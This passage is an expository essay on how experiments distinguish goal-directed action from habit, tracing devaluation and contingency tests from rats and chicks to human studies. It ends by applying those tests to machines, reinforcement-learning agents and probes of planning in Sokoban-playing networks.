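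Part of Hull's idea survived. He had claimed that r_G differs from one food to another and that its internal stimulus can help an animal choose what to do. In 1970 Milton Trapold taught rats to press one lever when they heard a tone and another when they heard a clicker. The rats learned faster when the two correct choices always earned different rewards, food pellets for one and sugar solution for the other, than when both earned the same reward. Apparently each sound made the rat anticipate a particular reward, which gave it an additional cue for choosing the lever. Trapold called this anticipation an expectancy, and his result does not depend on where in the body the expectancy occurs.

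Edwin Guthrie complained in 1935 that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" because it did not explain how an expectation produces movement. In Hull's theory, the rat moved because the feel of r_G had become associated with running and turning. Theorists who replaced r_G with an expectancy fitted the recordings better, but they needed another explanation of how expecting food leads a rat to go and get it.

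### Expecting food without acting to get it

An animal can expect food simply because a signal predicts it. Pavlov's dogs salivated for food they had done nothing to bring about. Hull's first theorem allows for this, because its derivation does not depend on anything the dog does to get the food. If a sound regularly precedes food, the sound's trace is still present when the dog eats, so the sound comes to evoke eating, or as much of eating as the dog can do without food.

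A rat could pass both tests of anticipation without taking a step towards the food. If an experimenter carried it along the alley in a basket every day and set it down in front of the mash, it might well salivate on the way, and it might refuse seeds if it found them there one day instead. Papini notes that contrast experiments have included procedures in which the reward arrives whatever the animal does. Even a rat that runs down the alley itself might be running out of habit, which in Hull's terms would be anticipation without direction.

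Elliott's rats changed how they ran, which a rat in a basket cannot do, but they changed only after finding the seeds at the end of a run. Finding the seeds could have weakened the habit of running, or produced an unpleasant reaction that interfered with it, even if the rats had never run for the sake of the mash. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make the mash unwanted outside the maze, before the rat runs again.

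## Testing whether the action depends on its expected outcome

Suppose the experimenter feeds the rat mash in its home cage, then gives it an injection that makes it ill. After a few such meals the rat refuses mash, and the experimenter puts it back at the start of the alley. A rat that ran because it wanted the mash should now hesitate, while one that ran from habit should set off as fast as before.

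Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. The *outcome* is the event that an action produces, such as the arrival of food. Tolman and Henry Gleitman ran a similar experiment in 1949. Their rats found food in both end boxes of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters then put the rats directly into one box and shocked them there. When the rats next ran the maze, most turned towards the other box, although no turn had ever led to a shock. They had combined what they knew about the turn with what they learned later about the box. But the shocks had changed the value of the box to the rats, while the food was as good as before.

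### Beliefs and desires as criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard for deciding when to explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), a reply to two critics. The standard requires experiments to show that the animal acts because it believes the action causes a certain outcome (an *instrumental belief*) and desires that outcome. *GOALIATH*, which sets out a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

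The experimenter tests for the desire by changing what the outcome is worth, and for the belief by changing whether or how the action causes the outcome. The second test is called a *contingency test*. In the strict modern sense, an action is *goal-directed* only if it depends on both the desire and the belief. According to *The three principles of action*, a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever after either change, but actual results are rarely this clear.

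*GOALIATH* also objects that the two criteria bring in more theory than a definition of a goal needs. The objection does not affect the tests, which measure only how far an action depends on its outcome. An experimenter can report that dependence without deciding whether the rat has beliefs in the full sense. Heyes herself later wrote more cautiously of "belief-like and desire-like representations" in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020).

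Most of the experiments use a lever instead of an alley because pressing a lever has no natural connection with eating. Animals tend to approach food, and places that signal food, even when approaching does them no good, so a run towards a food box is hard to interpret.

### Outcome devaluation step by step

The most careful version uses two levers and two foods:

1. The experimenter trains each rat on both levers, in separate sessions. For half the rats the left lever earns mash pellets and the right lever earns sugar solution, and for the other half it is the other way round.
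2. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one of the foods unwanted. Half the rats in each group lose their liking for mash and half for sugar. Illness after eating will do this. So will letting the rat eat its fill of one food just before the test, since this dulls its appetite for that food more than for others.
3. The rat then chooses between the levers for a few minutes, and neither lever delivers anything.
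4. Afterwards the experimenter offers the rat both foods, to check that it really refuses the one and accepts the other.

The test has to take place without reward. If pressing the left lever still produced mash, the rat would taste it, dislike it and soon press less, which could happen even if pressing were only a habit. When no food arrives, the rat can choose between the levers only by using what it learned in training.

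The second food helps rule out other reasons for pressing less. A rat that has been ill may be sluggish or afraid, and a rat that has just eaten is less hungry, so either might press less without any thought of what the lever produces. These effects should reduce pressing on both levers equally, so the experimenter looks for a drop on one lever relative to the other. The rat must also have kept track of which lever earned which food to produce that difference, so the two-lever test bears on the belief criterion as well as on desire.

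Here is an invented example. In the test, a rat makes 6 presses a minute on the lever that used to earn the devalued food and 14 on the other. The share of its presses that went to the devalued food is

6 / (6 + 14) = 0.30

where 0.50 would mean that devaluation had no effect. A sleepy rat that made 3 presses and 7 would have the same share, which is why the share is more useful than the number of presses.

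Counterbalancing, the swapping of levers and foods between groups, is necessary because a rat that simply prefers the right-hand lever could also produce a score of 0.30. Suppose every rat presses the left lever 6 times and the right lever 14 times, whichever food was devalued. Rats whose left lever earned the devalued food make 0.30 of their presses on that lever, while rats whose right lever earned it make 0.70. The average is 0.50, so the apparent effect disappears. If both groups score 0.30, a preference for one side can't be the reason.

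The rat in the example still makes 6 presses a minute for food it would refuse. Part of its pressing may be habit, its aversion may be incomplete, or it may be checking whether the lever still works. A share of 0.30 therefore shows that the outcome's value influenced the choice, but not how much of the rat's behaviour was habitual and how much was goal-directed.

### A null result and a positive one

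The early evidence favoured habit. In 1980 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, gave them an aversion to the food, and found that they still pressed as much as before when he tested them without reward. This result fits Thorndike's law of effect, in which a reward only strengthens a response and does not itself become part of what the animal learns.

A year later, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the opposite. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. In the test without reward, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

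Both groups had eaten both foods during training, and both had acquired an aversion, so neither general malaise nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference. The experimenters also checked in later sessions that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one they had earned by pressing.

A successful devaluation test counts against a pure theory of habit, but Hull's theory might explain the result. If a rat learns to refuse mash, hunger should evoke less of the r_G for mash (the small bodily reaction that anticipates eating it), which should then support pressing less. Hull never derived this prediction, but it means that the test, like latent extinction, leaves open whether the anticipation is in the brain or in such reactions.

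### How training changes the result

In 1982, Adams suggested one way to reconcile the findings. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 did not. The same action for the same food seemed to have begun as goal-directed and become a habit.

The effect of devaluation also depends on how pressing earns food. In 1983, Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Adams trained rats on either a *ratio schedule*, where food depends on the number of presses, or an *interval schedule*, where a press earns food only after some time has passed since the last reward. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on a ratio schedule.

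The reason may be that a rat on an interval schedule has little evidence that pressing faster brings more food. In a hypothetical case where one press in ten produces a pellet on average, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets about one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 30 times gets about three. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and waits for the next press, both rats get about one. Dickinson later extended this idea to long training. Once a rat presses at a steady rate, it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less, so its knowledge of the connection between pressing and food may stop controlling the action.

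But practice does not always produce a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on more than one response with more than one reward, and concluded in 1988 that the association between response and reward played a larger role as training went on. A rat that keeps moving between two levers also keeps comparing what they produce, which may protect it from forming habits. If so, the two-lever test has the best controls but is the least likely to detect a habit. To test whether a well-practised action has become habitual, an experimenter has to train each rat on one lever and rely on the weaker comparison between groups.

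### Learning what the food is worth

Changing a rat's hunger also changes the value of food, so a rat trained when full should press more when hungry. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes Bernard Balleine's 1992 test of this. He trained well-fed rats to press for an unfamiliar food, then made them hungry and tested them without reward. They pressed faster only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats trained when hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the food when full.

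Balleine's explanation was that a rat has to learn by experience how good a food is in each state of need, a process psychologists call *incentive learning*. The rat in his experiment was hungry and knew how to get the food, but did not yet know how much better hunger would make it taste.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same for thirst. Their rats pressed a lever for a flavoured drink while water was freely available. Before the test, the experimenters deprived some of the rats of water for 22.5 hours. Thirst raised the rate of pressing only in rats that had already tasted the drink when thirsty. When the lever delivered the drink again, both groups of thirsty rats worked hard for it, so the drink was equally rewarding to both groups.

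This result is difficult to explain with Hull's 1943 theory, in which a drive energises whatever habits the animal has, because a thirsty rat should then have pressed more at once. To rule out general excitement as the explanation, Lopez and Paredes-Olay also trained rats on two levers that delivered different drinks. The rats had tasted one drink when thirsty and the other when not. When tested thirsty and without reward, they favoured the lever for the drink they had tasted when thirsty.

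Illness may work in a similar way. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review earlier studies in which a rat became ill once after drinking sugar solution. The rat kept pressing for the solution until it tasted the solution again and found it unpleasant. However, Rescorla found in the 1990s that a single illness reduced pressing or chain-pulling even without a second taste.

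The apparatus may explain the disagreement. In the earlier studies the rat had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel. Balleine and colleagues therefore trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, half the rats received the injection at once and half six hours later, too late to associate it with the solution. The next day, without reward, the rats injected at once performed the second act less than the others did, but the first act just as much.

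The value of the solution could control the first act once the rats had found out what the solution was now worth, so the earlier difference between the two acts does not show that the first was a habit. When the solution was available again, the rats that had been injected immediately soon gave up both acts. In a further experiment, all the rats were ill after the solution, and some tasted it again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first act and left the second unchanged.

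The same rat can therefore seem habitual or goal-directed depending on which act the observer counts. In the alley, the rat leaves the start well before it reaches the food and pushes through the flap just before. If a rat sets out promptly after a bout of illness but stops at the flap, the experimenter should let it taste the mash again in its home cage and repeat the test before calling the running a habit.

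### Changing what the action causes

A contingency test leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes the rat's power to obtain it. One way to measure that power is to subtract the chance of food when the rat does not act from the chance of food when it does:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

The table uses invented chances for each second of a session.

| Arrangement | Food if the rat presses | Food if it does not | ΔP |
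|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Free food added | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Food withheld after a press | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

When the experimenter adds free food, pressing the lever no longer earns the rat anything extra, though food still follows pressing as often as before. Under an *omission schedule*, pressing prevents the rat from getting food it would otherwise have received. A rat that believes pressing causes food should in both cases give up that belief and stop pressing.

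These tests need controls too. Free food fills the rat up and draws it to the food tray, both of which reduce pressing. If each of two levers delivers a different food, the experimenter can provide one food free and see whether pressing for that food falls more than pressing for the other. On an omission schedule, where pressing prevents food from arriving, pressing might fade simply because it is no longer rewarded. The experimenter can compare each rat with a partner that gets food at the same moments, whatever the partner does. If the rat on the omission schedule stops pressing sooner than its partner, losing food by pressing has helped to reduce its pressing.

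Even with these controls, the rat experiences the new arrangement during the test, so some of the change in its behaviour may be ordinary strengthening and weakening of responses. The devaluation test avoids this problem by withholding food. A contingency test is most informative when the animal fails it, because an animal that keeps driving its food away is clearly not acting on knowledge of what its action causes.

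### Chicks that chased their food away

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a runway in which food moved away when a chick approached it. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, had learned to eat from a cup. A device tracked each chick's shadow and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for half of them, and half as far for the others.

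Suppose a chick stands 7.6 centimetres from the cup, the shortest distance in the experiment, and the cup moves in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If the chick walks 5 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moves 10 centimetres away and the gap grows to 12.6. If the chick walks 5 centimetres away, the cup follows by 10 and the gap shrinks to 2.6, so the chick can reach the food only by walking away from it. In the other group, a chick that walks 5 centimetres towards the cup gets 2.5 centimetres nearer.

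Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if the chick reached the cup within a minute. In some groups only the cup moved, and in others the walls the chick could see also moved.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Cup and visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

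The chicks in the right-hand column were neither weak nor uninterested. Some ran so fast that they slipped and fell, and on the last day, when the cup stood still, the group reached it on nearly every trial.

When only the cup moved, the chicks at first learned to walk to a piece of glittering tape on the wall, which marked the place where chick and cup would meet, then turn round and eat. As they became more skilled, they began to turn too early, saw the cup, and chased it away again. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose whole surroundings moved.

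One chick in the hardest condition succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, as if looking at the wall above the cup, and sidestepped until the tape was in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the other chicks, though it gave up sooner. Hershberger thought it succeeded by ignoring the cup.

Heyes and Dickinson hold that such behaviour fails the belief criterion, because the chicks kept approaching when approaching prevented them from eating. Hershberger himself thought that a chick does intend something, which is to see the cup grow larger, and that its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. This brings the chick to the cup in an ordinary room, but in his runway every correction increased the difference.

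The two readings are compatible. The chicks' running was directed at the food, in that the food controlled where they ran, but their running did not depend on what it achieved. Similarly, a homing torpedo with its rudder connected backwards would steer away from its target ship because it was tracking the ship. The chicks were very young and had hardly walked before, so older animals might do better. Hershberger allowed that a chick might in principle reorganise its responses, although none of his did.

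Animals can approach a signal for food even if they have never approached food itself. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, put food and water directly into chicks' mouths from hatching, so the chicks never walked up to either. The experimenters then lit a small disc before each feeding, on an omission schedule. The chicks still went to the disc and made feeding movements at it, but they did not do so when the disc was lit before sand instead.

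A pigeon will peck at a light that regularly comes before food, even though pecking does not produce the food. *Animal emotion* describes this as a feeding response to a signal, of the kind Pavlov studied, although it looks like an action performed for reward. Pigeons may go on pecking even when each peck cancels the food.

The rat's run down the alley to the box might likewise be an approach to a place that signals food, and devaluing the food would not by itself reveal this. In the studies that Balleine and colleagues review, rats pushed at the panel in front of the food tray less often once the food had made them ill, even before they tasted it again. Approach can therefore meet the desire criterion, by varying with the value of the food, and still fail the belief criterion. Before attributing both a belief and a desire to the rat, the experimenter would have to make the food move away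 when the rat runs towards it, as Hershberger did, or train the rat to do something other than approach.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff criticised this approach in 1995. Their general objection, as Heyes and Dickinson report it, was that no experiment can test a belief by itself. If a rat keeps pressing for food that has made it ill, one can always say that the rat believed the food had improved, or that it had some other desire. Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests paid too little attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

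Heyes and Dickinson had already accepted in 1990 that a failed test might mean only that the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. For example, a researcher might make hungry rats thirsty and expect this to alter how much they pressed a lever for sugar solution. If it did not, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the rats were acting from habit. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that the change does affect pressing, but only if the rats have consumed both the solution and food pellets when thirsty.

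Heyes and Dickinson argued that one must be prepared to give up an explanation at some point. People readily see purposes in sunflowers that turn to the light and in mimosa leaves that fold when touched. If an explanation by beliefs and desires is compatible with every possible result, it applies to the sunflower as well as to the rat. They therefore thought that scientists and philosophers had to specify conditions under which such an explanation fails, and complained that Allen and Bekoff had not done so.

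Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues that researchers should begin with several rough ideas of what it is for a mental state to be about something, rather than with a strict definition, and refine them by comparing species. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew its atomic structure, and a strict definition at the start would have prejudged what gold was. This is a good reason not to treat the two criteria as the final definition of having beliefs and desires. They can still be used as tests, since chemists also needed tests to distinguish gold from brass.

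Allen and Bekoff argued that Hershberger's chicks with the receding cup reached it on roughly 30 percent of trials, which might have been enough for them to keep believing that approaching leads to food, just as a gambler can believe that a machine pays out even if it usually does not.

In reply, Heyes and Dickinson published the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. The bird had learned that a light signalled food, so it pecked at the light, and each peck cancelled the food. Since the light no longer led to food, the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food returned, and so did the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Food that came when the bird held back revived the response, whereas on Allen and Bekoff's account occasional success after approaching should have sustained it. A bird that knew pecking cancelled the food would have learned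 from those same deliveries to keep holding back.

This argument is convincing for the pigeon, though that is only one bird. It is less convincing for the chicks, because some of them almost never succeeded by either route and so had little chance to learn that walking away was better. They might have persisted out of ignorance as much as from an inability to use what they knew. The chicks that first learned to walk to the tape are better evidence for Heyes and Dickinson, since they had found a method that worked and then lost it.

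Allen and Bekoff also doubted that a belief must lead to action that makes sense given that belief. A dog that expects a walk may tremble with excitement, and the trembling might come from a belief and a desire even though it does nothing to bring the walk about. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that this could happen, but saw no way to tell from the trembling alone whether it came from a belief and a desire or from a state that is not about anything.

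The disagreement about natural surroundings is harder to settle. Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution can make behaviour sensible without the individual understanding anything. Outside the laboratory, walking towards food nearly always brings an animal closer to it, so a chick that knows this can be told apart from one that merely approaches only in an unnatural arrangement. Responding to similar demands for laboratory work, Bekoff and Allen (1997) argue in *Cognitive Ethology* that too much control can impoverish an animal's surroundings and remove the cues it normally uses.

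*Animal emotion* mentions animal trainers who found that natural foraging and feeding behaviour kept interfering with the tricks they were teaching, even in tame raccoons. A raccoon that failed a contingency test on such a trick might still understand how to get food in other ways. Field observation can suggest which actions an animal is able to vary, so that the experimenter can test one of those, but a field record of animals doing what has always worked cannot replace the test.

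### Habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people form habits much as rats do. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks over either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. In the test that followed, volunteers trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days pressed as much as before.

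De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining, some modelled on Tricomi's experiment. Further attempts by other laboratories also failed. After long practice, people still adjusted their behaviour when the outcome lost its value.

Perhaps the training was too short, since a few hours at a computer are little compared with the years over which someone gets used to locking the front door. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game designed to be closer to daily life, which people played on their own phones when they liked. With longer training, people did become less sensitive to devaluation. Yet those who engaged with the game most were more likely to remain goal-directed, which practice alone cannot explain, because they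 had practised more and earned more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, people who learned more from the past success of their choices were also more goal-directed, although many researchers equate that way of learning with habit.

A test that gives people time to think may also hide a habit. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise pressing a different key for each symbol, then changed the correct key for some of the symbols. With time to prepare, the volunteers pressed the new key. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those with long practice often pressed the old one. They still had the habit but could override it when given time. A rat pressing a lever at its own pace may be able to override a habit in the same way.

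Contingency tests have not resolved the matter. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examined a test in which responding prevents the reward, and found no evidence of habit. The training may not have produced a habit, or the test may be too easy, since anyone who notices that rewards stop when they respond can work out the new rule and follow it deliberately.

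The opposite error is to count every insensitive response as a habit. Most experimenters define a habit by the link between situation and response, but identify it only by finding that a change in the outcome's value has no effect on the response. In rats, this can also happen because the aversion is weak, the animal has had too little experience of the food in its new state, or the act measured is too far from the meal. Someone who is full of crisps may keep pressing a button for them out of boredom, to help the experimenter, or to take them home for later. An observer who had listed only "eating crisps" as a possible goal would record a habit, even though the person was acting for a different goal.

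## Applying the tests to machines and reinforcement-learning agents

In a footnote to his 1937 address, Hull proposed a way to find out whether purely physical things can behave adaptively. The long way would be to deduce his six postulates from the physics of electrons and protons, which he thought physicists were very far from managing. As a shortcut, an engineer could build a machine from inorganic materials that obeyed the postulates. If Hull's deductions were valid, the machine would have to repeat its errors, vary its acts, strive, and show disappointment, as the theorems require. If it did all this when tested, one could say "with assurance and a clear conscience" that physical means were enough to produce adaptive behaviour.

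Such a machine would disprove the view that striving requires a non-physical mind, but it would not show that rats work in the same way. Thomas Ross, an engineer who built a maze-running machine in the 1930s, remarked that a working machine shows only that some machine can do the task, because very different mechanisms can usually produce the same result (quoted in Cordeschi, 1991, *The Discovery of the Artificial*).

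### Ellson's pendulum

Kaempffert's newspaper article *Uncanny Skill*, reprinted in 1934, reported that about twenty psychologists and physicists had built machines that imitated conditioned reflexes. Kaempffert considered it an abuse of words to say that any of these machines could think. Hull cites three of the machines in a footnote. In the one he built with Robert Krueger in 1931, learning consisted of charging electrical storage cells, and extinction consisted of discharging them. George Bennett and Lewis Ward's 1933 machine had two lamps that never lit together, so after conditioning it in effect chose between two responses.

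Douglas Ellson's 1935 machine was closest to a rat at a barrier. He hung a soft-iron pendulum between three electromagnets, X, Y and Z, and when he closed the circuit, the pendulum swung to the strongest. Ellson chose Z as the goal, although it started as the weakest. Each time the pendulum touched X or Y, an automatic device reduced that magnet's strength by 30. Touching Z ended the cycle and made Z stronger. Before the next cycle, X and Y usually recovered some of their lost strength, as a rat's extinguished habits do. The moves below follow from the strengths in Ellson's record, which Cordeschi reproduces.

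| Cycle | Strengths of X, Y and Z at the start | Where the pendulum swung |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 70, 30 | X, X, Y, X, Y, Z |
| 2 | 70, 50, 40 | X, Y, X, Z |
| 3 | 50, 40, 50 | X, Z |
| 4 | 40, 40, 60 | Z |

The pendulum made five errors in the first cycle, then three, then one, then none. Each of its moves matches the one Hull worked out in 1930 for an imaginary organism. Since Ellson built the machine to reproduce Hull's figures, the match is no evidence that animals learn this way, but it does show that a machine can carry out the process Hull described.

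The pendulum does fairly well if judged only by its movements. It repeats a failed response, switches to another while its surroundings stay the same, and improves with practice, which is roughly what Tolman meant by persistence and docility. But nothing in it anticipates Z. If Ellson had replaced Z with a different magnet of the same strength, the pendulum would have swung to the new one just as readily. Striving in Hull's sense requires an anticipatory goal reaction, r_G, and Hull had listed an artificial r_G among the problems that builders had yet to solve. He had also written in 1930 that simple trial and error might look purposive to a psychologist without involving the kind of purpose that includes a plan. The machines he cited in 1937 therefore supported his postulates about association and extinction, but they were not yet the machine he proposed.

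### Purpose as feedback

Ellson's pendulum had to learn before it looked purposive. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose without requiring learning. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They thought that signals from the goal must guide such behaviour at some point. In *negative feedback*, these signals keep correcting the behaviour while it is under way, by reducing the remaining error.

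A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because a clock's running leads to no final condition. The definition also allows for degrees. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim mid-strike, while a cat chasing a mouse constantly corrects its course and runs towards where the mouse will be.

Feedback offers another answer to the puzzle about time. The torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now, so a future collision doesn't have to cause the turn. Cordeschi notes that the psychologist Kenneth Craik, writing at about the same time, also used feedback to answer McDougall's claim that purpose involves causation "from in front".

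The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition is too broad, because nearly everything that happens ends with one object in some definite relation to another. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree reaches a final condition with respect to the tree, but nobody supposes that it was trying to. Requiring feedback would exclude the stone, but it would also exclude the snake's strike. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a scientist has to recognise purpose from the act itself and cannot rely on speculation about what is inside the thing that acts. They asked readers to imagine a car pursuing a man along a road to run him down. Their analysis of the car's behaviour would be much the same whether a person or instruments were steering.

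Taylor's other objection is harder to answer. People search for the fountain of youth, which does not exist, or for matches in a house that has none. A definition that explains purpose by a relation between the seeker and an object does not cover these searches, because there is no object. Missing matches also cannot send signals to correct the search. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object.

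For some machines, one can avoid the difficulty by locating the goal inside the device. A thermostat set to 25 degrees may be connected to a heater that can never get the house above 20. The house never reaches 25 degrees, but the setting exists, and the thermostat compares the present temperature with it. The torpedo has no such setting, and in an empty sea it detects no sound and so has no error to reduce. An engineer could make it circle until it detected a ship, and one might then describe it as searching, but only because of what it would do if a ship were there.

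Hull's r_G is more like the setting than the sound, since it can direct a rat to an empty box. But it could not direct anyone's search for the fountain of youth, because r_G is learned from earlier responses to the goal, and nobody has ever drunk from the fountain.

### Three agents at a junction

Ross's maze machine ran on wheels through twelve junctions, each with one blind path. On its first run it entered every blind path and backed out. A rotating disk recorded the correct turn at each junction, and on the next run the machine made no mistakes. The disk held no information about what lay at the end of the maze, so the machine would have gone just as directly to something useless.

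Modern *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, includes agents that are like Ross's machine in this respect and agents that are not. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish three kinds by what they store:

- A *model-free* agent stores a value for each action in each situation, which is the total reward it has learned to expect after taking that action. It does not store what the action leads to.
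- A *model-based* agent stores which situation follows each action and how much reward each situation brings. It calculates the value of an action when it has to choose, by following the steps forward.
- A *successor-representation* agent stores how often it can expect to be in each later situation after a given action, with distant visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each situation separately, and combines the two when it has to choose.

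In symbols, the value that the successor-representation agent gives to action *a* is

Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s)

where M(a, s) is the expected number of visits to situation s after action a, and R(s) is the reward there.

Suppose that all three agents have learned the same small maze. Turning left leads through room 1 to food worth 10, and turning right leads through room 2 to water worth 8. The two routes are equally long, so discounting for distance doesn't affect the choice and is left out here. All three agents turn left every time, but they get the value of turning left in different ways. The model-free agent has stored 10 for left and 8 for right. The model-based agent works out that left leads to room 1 and that room 1 leads to the food, which is worth 10. The successor-representation agent has learned that turning left leads to one visit to the food, and it multiplies that one visit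 by the food's value of 10.

The experimenter now makes the food worthless, as experimenters do with rats by making them ill. Each agent learns this by being placed directly in front of the food, without making the trip. Back at the junction, the model-based agent predicts that the left branch leads to food worth 0, so it turns right. The successor-representation agent multiplies its one expected visit to the food by 0 and also turns right. The model-free agent still has a value of 10 stored for turning left, so it turns left.

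For the second test, the experimenter restores the original values and swaps the contents of the rooms, so that room 1 now leads to the water and room 2 to the food. The agents learn about the swap only from trials that start inside the rooms. At the junction, the model-based agent calculates that left leads through room 1 to the water, worth 8, and right leads through room 2 to the food, worth 10, so it turns right. The successor-representation agent has corrected its predictions for the rooms, but its prediction for turning left at the junction still includes one visit to the food, because it has not made that turn since the swap. It therefore goes left, as does the model-free agent.

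| Agent | After training | Food worth 0 | Contents of the rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left (10 against 8) | Left (10 against 8) | Left (10 against 8) |
| Successor representation | Left (10 against 8) | Right (0 against 8) | Left (10 against 8) |
| Model-based | Left (10 against 8) | Right (0 against 8) | Right (8 against 10) |

A devaluation test alone therefore cannot identify the mechanism. If an agent turns right when the food loses its value, it may have a model of the maze or only a stored summary of where each turn leads. The swap would distinguish those two, but it alone cannot distinguish the successor-representation agent from the model-free one, so an experimenter needs both tests.

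As with rats, the result also depends on whether the agents can learn during the test. Suppose the model-free agent keeps learning, and after each step it moves the stored value halfway towards the reward received plus the value of the situation reached. On its first trip to the worthless food, the value of turning left stays at 10, because room 1 still has a value of 10 when the agent enters it. The value of room 1 then drops to 5. On the second trip, the value of turning left falls to 7.5, below the 8 for turning right, so on the third trip the agent turns right. An observer who began watching then would see all three agents behave alike. With artificial agents, the experimenter can switch learning off during the test.

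Further trips help less after the swap. Each trip to the left moves the model-free agent's value for that turn halfway towards 8, so it drops from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, and so on. The value never falls below the 8 stored for the right turn, so the agent keeps going left and never finds the food unless it sometimes turns right at random. The successor-representation agent calculates the same values.

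Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, observe that computational accounts of human behaviour typically associate goal-directed control with model-based planning and habit with model-free learning. The successor-representation agent fits neither category well. It responds to the current value of the food, which a habit does not, but it can act on an outdated prediction of where its action leads. In a 2017 study by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, human volunteers adjusted their choices more readily when rewards changed than when the route to them changed, as one would expect if they relied partly on a successor representation.

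A model-free agent can pass the devaluation test if its training prepared it for the change. Suppose it could always see a gauge showing the food's value, and had made many trips with the gauge at 10 and many with it at 0. It would have stored separate values for the two readings, so it would turn right as soon as the gauge dropped. The experimenter has to know the agent's training history to tell whether it is using stored values or calculating new ones, and should devalue the food in a way the agent has never encountered.

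### Planning without being given a model

The term "model-free" described what the agent in the maze stored, but when applied to a large neural network it describes only how the designers built and trained the network. They gave the network no model of the world to consult, though it may have formed something like one during training.

Two studies in 2025 looked for this in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner can get stuck there, so a careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a type of network, introduced by Arthur Guez and colleagues in 2019, that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve more puzzles when given extra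 time before moving, but a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might also produce that result.

Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested for the first condition with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about the agent's later moves that was not easy to extract from the board alone.

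Together, the readings for the whole board looked like routes from boxes to targets. In some examples the network marked a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one, which suggests that it was evaluating its plans. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest of the three, because it rests mainly on inspecting such examples. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five moves, the plans they read from it became more accurate with each round of computation.

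The probe readings, like the saliva recorded from dogs, were evidence of anticipation but not yet, in Hull's terms, of direction. To test for direction, an experimenter has to change the anticipation and nothing else, which is hard in a rat but possible in a network. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without changing the puzzle, they then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take and the first step of the long route as one it would take.

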